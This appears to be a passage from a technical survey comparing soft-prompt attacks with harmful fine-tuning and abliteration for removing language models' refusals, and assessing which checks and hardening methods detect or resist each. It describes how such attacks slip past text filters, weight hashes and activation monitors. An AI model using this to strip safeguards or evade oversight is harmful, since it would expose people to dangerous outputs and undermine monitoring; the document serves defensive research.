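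The type of soft prompt makes the biggest difference to the compute required. Suppose each prompt needs 50 passes over its training requests, and one pass over one request takes one unit of compute. Per-request prompts then take 50 units per request, while a universal prompt trained on 130 requests takes 6,500 units, however many new requests it later handles. Per-request prompts therefore take much less compute than the universal prompt for ten requests (500 units), but nearly eight times as much for 1,000 requests (50,000 units).

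Fine-tuning also has a fixed cost, so TamperBench's finding that soft prompts cost seven or eight times as much applies only to the number of requests in that test. If the ratio was 7.5 and the soft-prompt run covered all 313 requests in the StrongREJECT benchmark, each request cost about 2.4% of a fine-tuning run. Training a separate soft prompt for each request would then be cheaper than fine-tuning for up to about 40 requests. A universal prompt might be cheaper for larger numbers as well, but TamperBench does not seem to have included one.

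The ratio also leaves out the compute needed to search over training setups. Trying 40 fine-tuning setups took about five times as much compute as the single soft-prompt run. Trying 40 soft-prompt setups would have taken as much as 300 fine-tuning runs for each model, which Hossain and colleagues give as their reason for not doing so.

Schwinn and colleagues call soft prompts fast partly because their comparison is with attacks that search for text. On Llama 2, training a soft prompt for a single request took 1.2 seconds on average, while GCG, a well-known text attack, took about 22 minutes. The model first agreed to answer after an average of nine iterations, and the 1.2 seconds may cover only the time to reach that point. Hossain and colleagues trained each prompt for more than ten times as many iterations.

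Soft prompts also had the advantage that training them required no harmful answers. This matters less now that other methods don't need such answers either. *Fool's Gold* cites GRP-Obliteration, a reinforcement-learning method that removes a model's refusals using a single prompt with no example answer, while keeping the model useful. The same paper describes abliteration, which removes the refusal direction from a model and requires no training.

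A soft prompt also costs a little more to use. Twenty vectors add 10% to a 200-token input, while a merged LoRA adds nothing.

### What lasts, and who can use it

One person can fine-tune a model and share it, and others can then use it by typing text into ordinary software. With a soft prompt, each user needs the vectors and software that accepts them. The difference is not absolute, though. Promptfoo, which makes AI security testing tools, lists a soft-prompt attack that works through access to the model file.

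A soft prompt's temporary effect can be useful to researchers. Removing the prompt restores the original model exactly, which makes it easy to compare answers with and without refusals. Researchers can do the same with a LoRA kept in a separate file. After full fine-tuning, they can reliably restore the original model only from a saved copy of its weights.

A soft prompt or fine-tuned weights trained on one model are unlikely to work well on another. Soft-prompt vectors must be the same length as the model's embeddings, and even when the lengths match, the same numbers can mean different things in different models. Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, for example, both use 4,096 numbers per embedding but learned them separately. Similarly, a LoRA must fit the shapes of the model's weight matrices, and even then it may not work well because the weights themselves differ. Neither comparison tested this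 kind of transfer. The training examples are much easier to reuse, and Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned models from three families on the same harmful examples.

Turning a soft prompt into text would let attackers use it on models whose weights are private. Schwinn and colleagues tried replacing each trained vector with the nearest real token, but the text did not work as an attack. They had more success with text attacks that Llama 2 generated with a soft prompt in its input.

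### Capability and quality of answers

Fine-tuning can damage a model's other abilities, and it tends to do more damage when it removes more refusals. Across 48 combinations of model and attack, Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of −0.39 between the change in StrongREJECT score and the change in MMLU-Pro score. A correlation of −1 would mean that a larger rise in one always came with a larger fall in the other. The relationship is loose enough that a search can find settings that remove most refusals with little damage.

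A soft prompt cannot damage a model permanently, but it can make the model worse while it is in use. Nordby's small chat model, for example, ignored the question about a forgotten birthday. Schwinn and colleagues found that answers remained fluent, but fluency is a much weaker test than an exam such as MMLU-Pro.

Hossain and colleagues examined the quality of the answers themselves by reading ten responses from the assistant version of Llama 3 8B before and after LoRA fine-tuning. The model replied directly to five requests and refused three before fine-tuning, and it replied directly to all ten afterward. The researchers caution that a direct reply is not always harmful.

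Schwinn and Geisler read 40 responses to soft prompts to check their judge model's labels. They disagreed with one of the 20 labelled harmful and three of the 20 labelled harmless, so the labels probably did not overstate success. But the responses depended heavily on the vectors' starting values. When training started from a row of the letter "x", the models produced the agreeing opening and then more x's.

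Schwinn and colleagues also compared the two methods using a toxicity classifier. Llama 2's answers scored significantly higher for toxicity with a soft prompt than after fine-tuning. This is only weak evidence in favour of the soft prompt as an attack, because the classifier often misses harm that is not explicit.

Fine-tuning has a clearer advantage when the model lacks a skill, as in the digit-counting test by Petrov and colleagues. Neither head-to-head study tested whether its attack gave a model new harmful knowledge.

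The table compares a small LoRA with both types of soft prompt. "Untested" means that none of these studies tested the point.

| | Per-request soft prompt | Universal soft prompt | LoRA fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained numbers for Llama 2 7B | 81,920 for each request | 81,920 in total | About 4.2 million in total |
| Training cost as requests increase | Rises in proportion | Fixed | Fixed |
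| Success on Llama 2 7B | 100% on training requests, with 20 chances | 91.6% to 93.6% on new requests | 88.8% on new requests |
| StrongREJECT score in TamperBench | Mild increase at 7 to 8 billion weights | Untested | 0.81 on average |
| Effect lasts without the added vectors or matrices | No | No | Yes, once merged |
| Trained numbers work on another model | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| General test scores during use | Untested | Untested | Can stay within 10% of the original |
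| Factual accuracy of harmful answers | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Ability to add new skills | Can store a single answer | Prefixes failed in toy models | Succeeded in toy models |
| Ability to add harmful knowledge | Untested | Untested | Untested |

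## Which checks notice a soft prompt and which notice altered weights

Comparing a model's weights with the published ones detects fine-tuning but not a soft prompt, which changes only the model's input. Accepting only text as input blocks soft prompts but does nothing about fine-tuned weights. Filtering the model's answers should work equally well against both methods. None of these checks helps much if the attacker controls the machine that runs the model.

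### Filters that read the request

An input filter classifies a request before the model answers it. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service filters both requests and answers by default, and returns an error if either exceeds a severity threshold for a category such as violence or self-harm.

Such a filter reads text, and a soft prompt contains none. If a user sends "Name a yellow fruit." along with five trained vectors, the filter receives the same 20 characters as it would without them, so its output cannot change. People who attack a model through text often have to disguise what they want, and the disguise can also prevent a filter from detecting the request. Soft prompts and fine-tuning remove the refusal, so the user can ask plainly. A filter that classifies requests by topic should therefore catch as many of these plain requests as it would on an unmodified model. But a flagged request is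 not evidence that anyone has tampered with the model, because the filter would flag the same request if the model were about to refuse.

Other filters look for text with high perplexity, which makes it easy to flag the gibberish-like strings that some text attacks add. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Embedding Poisoning*, studied a related attack that slightly changes the embeddings of the user's own words before they reach the first layer. They point out that a perplexity scan misses this attack because it leaves the text and the weights unchanged. A perplexity scan would also miss a soft prompt sent with an ordinary request. It would miss most fine-tuned models too, although a model trained to comply only after a fixed trigger might need an odd-looking string in the request.

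Yuan and colleagues tested their attack against SmoothLLM, a defence that scrambles several copies of a request and follows the majority of the responses. With many attempts allowed per request, the attack succeeded 96.4% of the time across six models without the defence and 97.3% with it. On Gemma 7B, the rate rose from 82.7% to 100%. They explain that scrambling rarely affected the words the attack relied on, and that the attack had to succeed on only five of ten copies. SmoothLLM also classifies responses mainly by looking for particular words, so classification errors may account for part of the increase. Scrambling the text would also leave a soft prompt's vectors unchanged, although this attack did not use a soft prompt.

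A text filter is much weaker when the whole request arrives as vectors. *Prompt Obfuscation for Large Language Models* (2024) notes that software cannot accurately convert a vector back into tokens unless the vector is in the lookup table. The paper uses this property to hide the written instructions that companies give their models.

According to NVIDIA's *Prompt Embeddings* page for its Dynamo serving software, if a request contains both text and vectors, the software ignores the text. A filter that read only the text would therefore check words the model never receives. NVIDIA presents vector input as a privacy feature because users can convert confidential text into vectors before it reaches the server, but this also leaves the host with no words to check.

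### Weight-integrity checks

A weight-integrity check usually relies on a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string called a digest. The common SHA-256 function produces a 256-bit digest, and changing a single weight in a 14-gigabyte file will almost certainly change it. The publisher lists the digest of every file and signs the list with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm who signed it. Without the signature, someone who replaced the weights could also replace the list.

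The Open Source Security Foundation has published a signing format that covers a model's weights, configuration, tokenizer files and datasets as one unit. The software package *model-signing 1.1.1* first checks that the signature is valid, then recomputes the digests and compares them with the signed list. NVIDIA signs each model version in this format, and IBM's *Signature verification* explains how to check IBM's signed Granite models. AI News reports that a European standard, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), requires developers to supply hashes of model components so that others can verify them.

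A fully fine-tuned model or a model with a LoRA merged into it fails a check of the weights' digest. A soft prompt passes because it is stored in a separate 164-kilobyte file of vectors and leaves the weights unchanged. A LoRA kept in a separate file also passes if the check covers only the original model. The operator therefore needs to verify every file the software loads.

A model can fail the check even if nobody removed its refusals. A copy fine-tuned for customer service would fail, and so would one stored at lower precision to save memory. A model can also pass and still be unsafe, because its publisher may have removed its refusals before signing it.

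Another gap is that a downloaded model can come with code as well as weights. Yuan and colleagues' attack relied on added code that changed the embeddings while the model ran. They recommend hashing the model's files and scanning for code that interferes with its layers, although they expect cost and practicality to be a challenge in industry. Signing all of a model's files as one unit would help, because checking the signature would detect code that someone altered after the publisher signed it.

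File checks cannot detect vectors that a user sends while the model is running, which is part of the case for checking integrity at the embedding layer itself. Yuan and colleagues argue that protecting the weights is not enough, because safety tuning assumes that the embeddings represent the request accurately. They do not specify an exact test, but a simple one would compare the vector entering the first layer at each position, xᵢ, with the table's embedding for the recorded token tᵢ:

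xᵢ = E(tᵢ) for every position i.

This test compares each input vector with the recorded token's embedding in the model's own table. If the recorded token is "yellow" but the vector differs from the embedding of "yellow", something has changed the vector. A soft prompt would also fail, because its vectors correspond to no tokens. Fine-tuned weights would pass, because the test uses the fine-tuned model's own table. The test would therefore complement a weight-integrity check well, although anyone who controls the serving software could turn the test off.

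A running model can also differ from the files on disk. The *Security* page for vLLM, a popular open-source program for running language models, lists a command that can update a model's weights while the model is running. The server's ordinary access key does not protect this command. vLLM recommends putting the server behind a proxy that blocks every command users do not need.

Attestation is meant to cover running models. The machine provides signed evidence of what it is running, which a remote customer can check. In a draft posted by the Internet Engineering Task Force, Sharif points out that OpenSSF's signatures cover stored files but not a model's outputs. Sharif proposes signatures that link outputs to a specific model version and its training data, and says that no production system provides them for individual responses. The draft is an individual proposal, not a standard. Even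 these signatures might not reveal a soft prompt, because the named model would have produced the answer. The signed record would also have to cover the input vectors.

### Checks on vectors and adapter files

The simplest defence against a soft prompt is to reject vector input. vLLM's *Prompt Embedding Inputs* says that the server accepts vectors only if the operator turns the feature on. It warns operators to do so only for trusted users, because vectors of the wrong shape may crash the server, and does not mention the model's refusals.

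NVIDIA's Dynamo also leaves the feature off by default. When it is on, the software checks that the data has the right encoding and is between 100 bytes and 10 megabytes. A 20-vector soft prompt for a model with 4,096 numbers per embedding takes up about 328 kilobytes at four bytes per number, well within this range. vLLM's default limit, meant to stop requests from exhausting the server's memory, is two gibibytes, enough for about 131,000 such vectors. Both limits restrict only the size of the data, not how the vectors affect the model.

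Some hosts have good reasons to accept vectors. AWS's *Prompt embeddings on Neuron* gives the example of another system, such as an image encoder or a retrieval pipeline, that has already produced the embeddings. A host in this position could instead measure how closely each vector p resembles a real token:

s(p) = maxⱼ (p · eⱼ) / (|p| |eⱼ|),

where eⱼ runs over the embeddings in the table. This is the highest cosine similarity between the vector and any token. Ordinary text converted into vectors scores 1, and the host could flag anything below a chosen threshold.

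Some evidence suggests that soft prompts would stand out. Bailey, Ahdritz and colleagues (2023), in *Soft Prompting Might Be a Bug, Not a Feature*, found that soft prompts occupy regions of the embedding space distinct from those that contain natural language. They argue that soft prompts could leave deployed models open to manipulation because nobody can currently interpret them. *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* gives a harmless example, a soft prompt trained to make a model's answers concise. Its nearest tokens included "London" and a Korean word meaning "became", all with cosine similarities of around 0.09. If 32,000 token embeddings pointed in random directions in 4,096 dimensions, a random vector's best match would be about 0.065. Real embeddings are not random, but 0.09 is still a very poor match.

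Other results are less encouraging for a distance test. Lester and colleagues found that the nearest tokens to their trained vectors formed clusters of related words, while those nearest to random vectors did not. This need not contradict Bailey and colleagues' findings, because a vector's nearest tokens can be meaningful even if they are all far away. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) trained soft prompts for models that handle both images and text, and found that the nearest text tokens stayed close to those at the start of training. A soft prompt that starts from real words may therefore remain near them.

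The same study found that when a soft prompt replaced the missing name of an object, its nearest neighbours were vectors for pieces of images showing that object. A test that allows image vectors might therefore let some soft prompts through, while a stricter test would block the images. All these soft prompts were for ordinary tasks, and none of these findings came from testing a detector. A host would still need to know how many attacks a threshold misses and how many legitimate inputs it blocks.

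Yuan and colleagues suggest replacing each suspicious vector with its nearest token instead. Suppose "yellow" has the embedding (3, 4) and the server receives (3.2, 3.9). The cosine similarity is 0.999, so the server can restore the original with little loss. A soft-prompt vector of (−5, 1) has a similarity of −0.43 with "yellow", so replacing it would undo most of its training. This might work against soft prompts, since the ones Schwinn and colleagues trained stopped working after the same replacement. However, an attacker who knew about the replacement might train soft prompts differently.

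Soft prompts and LoRAs can also reach a server as adapter files, which modify a model without replacing it. Earlier versions of vLLM could load a soft prompt from a file if a request specified the file's location and the number of vectors. vLLM removed this feature in version 0.10.0, but current versions can still load LoRAs while running. Loading LoRAs this way is off by default, and the documentation calls it "not a secure operation" and advises restricting it to trusted administrators.

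An operator can often tell a soft prompt from a LoRA by shape, because a soft prompt is a single matrix and a LoRA is made of pairs of matrices. But an adapter that labels film reviews can have the same shape as one that removes refusals, so the operator has to load the adapter and test the model's behaviour to find out what it does.

### Screening of tuning data and tests of the result

A company that trains models for customers can inspect the training data. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) puts harmful fine-tuning and jailbreaks in the same broad class because both affect the model through data. But the data enters at different points, so screening the training examples does not check what a user later puts in the input.

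Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes two checks on fine-tuning for GPT-4 and GPT-4o models. Before training, Microsoft scans the customer's data for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm, and stops the job if it finds content above a set severity. After training, it simulates conversations with the tuned model and blocks deployment if too many responses are harmful. Customers cannot change the thresholds.

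Scanning the training data misses cases where a model loses its refusals by accident. In Guo and colleagues' tests, harmless examples undid most of Qwen2.5 7B's refusals, and a scan should have found nothing in them to block. Yuan and colleagues also cite a 2025 study in which harmful training data got past moderation.

Testing the tuned model is more informative because it measures the behaviour the company cares about. It would probably have detected the change in Qwen2.5, but smaller changes are easier to miss. If a model gives a harmful answer to 1% of the requests in some category, a test with 100 independent requests has about a 37% chance of producing no harmful answers (0.99¹⁰⁰). A model trained to comply only after a fixed trigger could also pass if the test never includes the trigger.

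Both stages of checking a soft prompt depend on who trains it. A company that trains one for a customer can scan the training examples and test the model with the vectors in place. Someone who trains a soft prompt on their own computer gives the company no data to scan, and the company's model passes every test run without the vectors.

### Monitors of activations and answers

An activation monitor reads the vectors between a model's layers while the model processes a request. It might be a small classifier that estimates whether the request is harmful, regardless of how the model responds. This could work on altered weights, because the activations of the three code-writing models mentioned earlier still contained a detectable sign of harm after harmful fine-tuning. But a monitor built for the original model might do worse, because fine-tuning can change how the activations represent the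 same information.

The case for using such a monitor on soft prompts is less direct, because it assumes that soft prompts suppress the refusal signal without hiding the harmfulness signal. If that holds, a strong harmfulness signal with a weak refusal signal would be suspicious in either kind of attack. Researchers have evaded activation monitors, so such a monitor is not a dependable safeguard by itself.

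An output filter checks the finished answer, so it works the same way whether the answer came from altered weights or a soft prompt. It doesn't need access to the vectors, the weights or the request. The difficulty is deciding which answers are harmful. Yuan and colleagues describe responses to a request for tips on manipulating slot machines, which HarmBench's classifier frequently flagged and Llama Guard 3 classified as safe.

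A developer who uses two filters must decide what to do when they disagree. Suppose each catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, and their errors are independent. Blocking an answer if either filter flags it would catch 99% of harmful answers but block 9.75% of harmless ones. Blocking it only if both flag it would cut false alarms to 0.25% but catch only 81% of harmful answers. Real classifiers often make mistakes on the same answers, so combining them would help less than these figures suggest.

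### The checks in four settings

On a self-hosted open-weight model, the checks can protect an honest operator but cannot stop one who wants to remove the refusals, because that person can skip the signature check, turn on vector input and remove the filters. An honest operator can verify the complete download, leave vector input and run-time LoRA loading off, and block commands that change the running model. Filters on requests and answers would catch some of what these measures miss.

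Outsiders using a text-only service cannot insert a soft prompt, and they can change the weights only if the company offers fine-tuning. OpenAI stopped accepting new fine-tuning customers on May 7, 2026, and its remaining active customers will be unable to start training jobs from January 6, 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires the models they are based on, so tests of their answers will still matter. Microsoft announced that from April 2026 it would be the only provider of fine-tuning for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

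Customers can verify the least about a text-only service. They cannot hash weights they never receive, so without attestation they have to trust the company's account of which model it runs. The company can use every check described here.

A service that accepts vectors from customers carries different risks from one that trains soft prompts for them. IBM's *Prompt tuning* documentation describes the second kind. The customer supplies pairs of inputs and outputs, IBM's software trains the vectors, and the customer then sends ordinary text to the tuned model. The host can scan the examples and test the result, much as Microsoft does for fine-tuning.

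IBM has since deprecated prompt tuning in the cloud version of its AI platform, as *What's new for watsonx as a Service* announced on June 19, 2025. Tripathy (2025), in *Watsonx.ai v2.3 is now generally available*, announced its removal from the version that customers install themselves. Upgrading that version also deletes existing prompt-tuned deployments. Neither notice mentions safety as a reason.

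A service that accepts vectors directly is more exposed, because it never receives the training data. Nordby argues that soft prompts are a realistic way to attack a deployed model only if the deployment gives access to the weights and the input embeddings. A host that offers an open-weight model and accepts vectors meets both conditions, since anyone can train a soft prompt on a downloaded copy and send it to the host. The attacker could already run the downloaded copy without safeguards, so they mainly gain the use of the host's hardware, which matters most for models too large to run at home.

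The host can keep the feature for its own systems without opening it to users. NVIDIA's *Prompt Embeddings* guide for NIM, another of its serving products, describes a proxy that validates requests, converts text into vectors and forwards them to the model. If users can reach only the proxy, and it accepts only text, they cannot supply their own vectors. The host can also run a text filter at the proxy before the text is converted.

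**An organisation that loads a third party's adapter** will usually find that the original model's signature is valid, which may give false reassurance. A separate signature on the adapter would confirm who published it and that nobody has changed it since, but the publisher may have removed the refusals, deliberately or by accident. According to AI News, the ETSI standard requires operators to justify using poorly documented components and to record the security risks.

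The most useful check is to run the same harmful and harmless requests through the model with and without the adapter. This works for both a LoRA and a soft prompt, and it can also reveal accidental damage to other abilities. The organisation should load exactly the files it tested, which it can confirm with a hash, and check the package for unexpected code. For a soft prompt, it must also ensure that the vectors can come only from the approved file.

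The table distinguishes between what each check's design implies and what researchers have measured. "None" in the last column means that no source discussed here tested the check against either method.

| Check | Soft prompt, by design | Altered weights, by design | Test results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic filter on text | Reads the request if it arrives as text, but not the vectors | Reads the request | None |
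| Test for odd wording | Finds nothing in the vectors | Finds nothing, except perhaps a trigger | None; scrambling the text did not stop a related attack on embeddings |
| Hash or signature of the original model | Passes | Fails for full fine-tuning or a merged LoRA; passes for a separate LoRA | None |
| Refusing vector input | Blocks it | No effect | None |
| Comparing vectors with real tokens | Flags vectors far from any token | No effect | Some soft prompts for ordinary tasks were far from real tokens; no detection rate for attacks |
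| Replacing vectors with the nearest tokens | Discards much of what training added | No effect | Llama 2 soft prompts stopped working as attacks |
| Hash or signature of an adapter file | Detects later changes, not a harmful purpose | Detects later changes to a LoRA, not a harmful purpose | None |
| Screening of tuning data | Possible only if the host does the training | Possible only if the host does the training | Harmless data removed refusals; harmful data got past moderation |
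| Testing the tuned model | Measures lost refusals if the vectors are in place | Measures lost refusals | Tests found large losses with both methods |
| Activation monitor | May still detect a harmful request | May still detect a harmful request | Harm was still detectable in three fine-tuned models; researchers have evaded monitors |
| Output filter | Reads the answer | Reads the answer | Two classifiers disagreed about answers from a related attack |

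## Training models to resist both

Researchers have tried to make refusal harder to remove by giving safety-tuned models extra training. Most of these models still fail against a stronger version of the attack they were trained to resist, or against a different attack. Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the pretraining data has worked better so far, because the model then has less of it for a soft prompt or fine-tuning to bring out.

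### What each method trains

Circuit breakers act on the activations that a model has while it writes a harmful answer, whatever made it start. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, kept a frozen copy of the original model and trained a LoRA on a second copy. On harmful texts, they minimised

L = max(0, cos(h, h′)),

where h is the original model's activation vector and h′ is the hardened model's. If h is (3, 4), an unchanged h′ has a loss of 1, while an h′ of (4, −3) is at a right angle to h and has a loss of 0. On ordinary conversations and proper refusals, a second loss penalised any distance between h and h′, so that the rest of the model's behaviour stayed the same. A model hardened this way tends to become incoherent once it begins a harmful answer. The objective does not refer to any particular attack, so Zou and colleagues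 hoped it would work against attacks absent from training, including soft prompts.

Contrastive representation learning (CRL) extends circuit breakers with a triplet loss, which in its general form is

L = max(0, d(a, p) − d(a, n) + m),

where d is a distance. The loss reaches zero once the vector a is closer to p than to n by at least the margin m. If a is 3 away from p and 2 away from n, and the margin is 1, the loss is 2. According to Hossain and colleagues, CRL uses this loss to pull the activations for different harmful prompts together, which leaves the model with too little detail to answer any of them well. Its developers designed it for attacks through text and embeddings.

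Latent adversarial training (LAT) makes a model practise under attack. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, describe it as fine-tuning a model while perturbations to its activations push it towards unwanted behaviour. A simplified version of the objective is

minimise over θ the maximum over δ of L(θ, h + δ), with a limit on the size of δ,

where L is low when the model responds safely. The training program looks for the change δ that does most to bring out the unwanted response, then updates the weights θ so that the model responds safely anyway. A soft prompt also works by shifting activations, so LAT should help against one. But an attacker's vectors need not respect the limit on δ.

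TAR, short for tampering attack resistance, simulates attacks on the weights. Suppose a developer wants a model to keep answering in English even after someone fine-tunes it on French. The training program makes a temporary copy of the model, fine-tunes the copy on French for several steps, and measures how readily it now answers in French. It then adjusts the original so that the next copy will do so less. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, write the objective as an average over simulated attacks A:

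minimise E[L(A(θ))] + λR(θ),

where L measures how far the attacked copy prefers harmful answers to refusals, and R penalises changes in how the original handles harmless text. The original version of TAR simulates 64 fine-tuning steps in every round, which makes it expensive to run.

SEAM allows harmful fine-tuning to proceed but makes it damage the model. The main term in its loss is the cosine similarity between the gradients of the loss on harmful answers and the loss on harmless answers. Minimising this term pushes the two gradients towards opposite directions. Suppose the harmful gradient is (1, 0), and the attacker takes a step of 0.1 against it. If the harmless gradient is (0.6, 0.8), the step also lowers the loss on harmless answers by about 0.06. If SEAM has turned the harmless gradient to (−0.8, 0.6), the same step raises that loss by about 0.08, so the model gets worse at harmless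 tasks as it learns to comply with harmful requests. SEAM also trains the model to refuse and makes harmful answers less likely, but the cosine term has no effect on an attacker who never fine-tunes.

| Method | What the training aims for | Main attack it was built to resist |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | Scrambled activations during harmful answers | Attacks through the input |
| CRL | Similar activations for all harmful prompts | Attacks through text and embeddings |
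| LAT | Safe responses despite perturbed activations | Attacks that bring out hidden behaviour |
| TAR | Refusals that survive simulated fine-tuning | Harmful fine-tuning |
| SEAM | Loss of general ability during harmful fine-tuning | Harmful fine-tuning |

### The circuit-breaker dispute

Zou and colleagues tested circuit breakers on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B under nine attacks and with no attack. The average success rate fell from 76.7% to 9.8% on Mistral and from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama. For soft prompts, it fell from 92.1% to 15.7% on Mistral and from 80.4% to 9.6% on Llama. Scores on capability tests dropped by less than 1%, but Llama's refusal rate on everyday requests rose from 2.2% to 6.2%.

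Schwinn and Geisler found these last two figures suspicious because, in other areas of machine learning, an attacker who can change a continuous input without limit should succeed every time. They took a success rate near 10% as a sign that the attack had been poorly trained. In their re-evaluation, described earlier, a better-trained soft prompt raised the rates to more than 50%, and to 100% when one success in 20 responses was enough. The same procedure reached 100% on Llama 2, Vicuna and Mistral models without circuit breakers, and they stress that the weakness is not unique to circuit breakers.

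Part of the gap between 10% and 100% comes from the counting rule. If each response to a request had an independent 10% chance of being harmful, 20 responses would include at least one harmful response 88% of the time. More responses also give the judge model more chances to err. A judge that wrongly flags 2% of harmless responses would flag at least one in 20 about a third of the time. The one false alarm that Schwinn and Geisler found by hand did not affect their result, because other responses to the same request were harmful. The 20-response rule is fair for open-weight models, because someone running a model at home can generate as many responses as they like.

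The dispute shows how easily a weak test can make a defence look strong. Zou and colleagues' attack worked well on the ordinary models, so it would have passed a basic check. Its weakness appeared only on the hardened models, where success depended much more on how the vectors were trained. To know whether a defence works, a developer therefore has to tune the attack against that defence, and preferably let someone else try too.

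Claims about resistance to fine-tuning have the same problem. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that developers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps. When other researchers tested the defences, the best lasted only several hundred steps.

Schwinn and Geisler call access to the embeddings an unrealistically strong assumption for proprietary models and consider it relevant mostly to open-weight ones. Zou and colleagues had described the attack in nearly the same words. The 100% result is therefore little evidence of how well circuit breakers protect a service that accepts only text. Schwinn and Geisler also mention that other testers were finding handwritten text attacks that worked, but they give no success rates for those.

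### Hardened models in TamperBench

Hossain and colleagues tested five hardened versions of Llama 3 8B released by other researchers. Each used a different method: circuit breakers, CRL, LAT, TAR or ReFAT, which simulates the removal of the refusal direction during training. After the malicious attacks, all the versions except TAR refused about 9% to 13% of harmful requests, similar to the ordinary model's 10%.

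CRL gave some protection against accidental loss of refusal. After harmless fine-tuning, the CRL-trained model had an average StrongREJECT score of 0.26, compared with 0.35 for the ordinary model. Under malicious attacks, both averaged 0.85.

TAR did better, refusing 38% of harmful requests after malicious attacks. It also lowered the score under the worst attack by 0.12, to about 0.76. But even before any attack, the TAR model scored only 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the ordinary model. Some of this gap arose because the model often wrote out an answer without giving its letter. When a language model graded the answers instead, the score rose to 24%, still a severe loss. The original TAR paper also reported a fall from 67.3% to 54.7% on the easier MMLU test.

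This loss also makes TAR's lower harmfulness score harder to interpret, because poor answers lower the score too. The higher refusal rate shows that TAR preserved some refusals, but it cannot explain the missing knowledge.

Released models might not represent their defence methods well, so Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three eight-billion-parameter models, with similar results. On the assistant version of Llama 3 and on Qwen3, four defences left the average score under malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended level. TAR reduced the score from 0.85 to 0.79 on the Llama assistant and had no effect on the other two models.

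Two more defenses, CTRL and T-Vaccine, cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 7% and 9%, below the 10% expected from guessing among ten options. Harmfulness after attacks still stayed at 0.70 or higher. CTRL rewrites training data so that safe answers are more predictable, while T-Vaccine safety-tunes selected layers while perturbing their activations. CTRL's central idea may not have caused the damage, because ordinary training on the same data hurt the model just as badly.

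The defences looked more useful against a weaker attack, which used a short training run with only 2% harmful examples. Booster trains a model so that a step of harmful fine-tuning has less effect. Tuning its settings lowered Qwen3's score after the weaker attack from 0.56 to 0.07, but lowered the pretrained Llama 3's score only from 0.56 to 0.41. Under the full-strength attack, every configuration still scored at least 0.82.

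A company that tunes models for customers might reasonably want this kind of protection. It can screen the data and limit the length of training, so the attacks that get through are more likely to be weak. These restrictions don't apply to someone who downloads a model and tunes it themselves.

### Simpler methods against hardened models

TAR and SEAM are designed to stop attackers who fine-tune the model. Kuo and colleagues tested them against abliteration, which removes the refusal direction from the weights without training, and against an attacker who supplies the opening of the model's answer. They applied each defence to the assistant version of Llama 3.1 8B and tested it with three sets of harmful requests. The table gives attack success rates.

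| Requests | Model | No attack | Fixed opening | Abliteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | Ordinary | 13% | 20% | 85% |
| BeaverTails | SEAM | 2% | 6% | 73% |
| BeaverTails | TAR | 5% | 9% | 26% |
| AdvBench | Ordinary | 5% | 10% | 97% |
| AdvBench | SEAM | 0% | 7% | 96% |
| AdvBench | TAR | 4% | 13% | 62% |
| HarmBench | Ordinary | 7% | 11% | 97% |
| HarmBench | SEAM | 1% | 10% | 93% |
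| HarmBench | TAR | 29% | 27% | 33% |

SEAM made the model refuse more often when nobody attacked it, but gave little protection against abliteration. Its objective would suggest this result, since abliteration involves no harmful gradient for the self-destructive term to use against the attacker. TAR held up better, but its HarmBench figures are unreliable because Kuo and colleagues report 33% for abliteration in one place and 77% in another, for what they describe as the same test. The rate with no attack was already 29%, so the paper's summary that the defences started below 10% does not fit this case.

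The abliteration figures also count a request as a success if any of 96 variants of the edit worked. A single variant, chosen using separate requests, was much less reliable against SEAM, succeeding on 58% of requests from BeaverTails, 84% from AdvBench and only 8% from HarmBench. Trying five variants raised these rates to 69%, 95% and 90%, so the attack needs only a little searching.

TAR again greatly reduced the model's general ability. The TAR-hardened model scored 47.4% on MMLU, compared with 68.0% for the ordinary model and 63.0% for SEAM. Abliteration changed these scores by no more than 1.5 points, so an attacker who uses it loses little of the model's ability.

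Kuo and colleagues propose abliteration-resistant tuning (ART) as a partial remedy. ART works like TAR but simulates abliteration instead of fine-tuning, and trains the model so that the abliterated copy is less likely to produce harmful answers. On Gemma 3 1B, ART reduced the success rate of abliteration from 93% to 49%, but it also increased the share of harmless instructions the model refused from 0% to 11%.

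On Llama 3.1 8B, ART cut the success rate of abliteration from 99% to 65%, but fine-tuning succeeded about 77% of the time with or without it. TAR alone reduced the success rate of fine-tuning to about 50%. Combining the two reduced it to 43%, and abliteration's to 67%. Each method seems to protect mainly against the attack simulated in training, so an attacker can choose one that was not simulated. Kuo and colleagues conclude that reliable protection will require removing the harmful knowledge itself. They did not test soft prompts, but the same reasoning applies.

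### Defences that an operator can add

Changing input embeddings can also make a model safer. In *Test-Time Safety Alignment*, Saglam and Kalogerias (2026) adjust the embeddings of each request until the model's response is harmless. A moderation service scores the response in 13 categories of harm, and the adjustments are meant to lower the highest score.

The service does not supply gradients, so the program estimates one. It adds small random changes U to the embeddings, scaled by a number μ, and compares the scores:

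g = average of [(Φ(X + μU) − Φ(X)) / μ] U.

Suppose X is a single number and the response scores 0.60. If adding 0.1 to X lowers the score to 0.50, the estimated slope is −1, so the program increases X. It repeats these steps until the score falls below a threshold, while keeping the embeddings close to the originals.

Before the adjustment, the service flagged 218 responses from Llama 3.1 8B and 165 from Qwen3 14B on 2,000 text prompts written to get around safety tuning. Afterward, it flagged none from either model. Flagged responses from Gemma 3 1B fell from 278 to 59, and Saglam and Kalogerias suggest that its safety tuning may be too weak for the method to build on. The extra computation took an average of 12 seconds for Llama and 28 for Qwen3 on the prompts that needed it.

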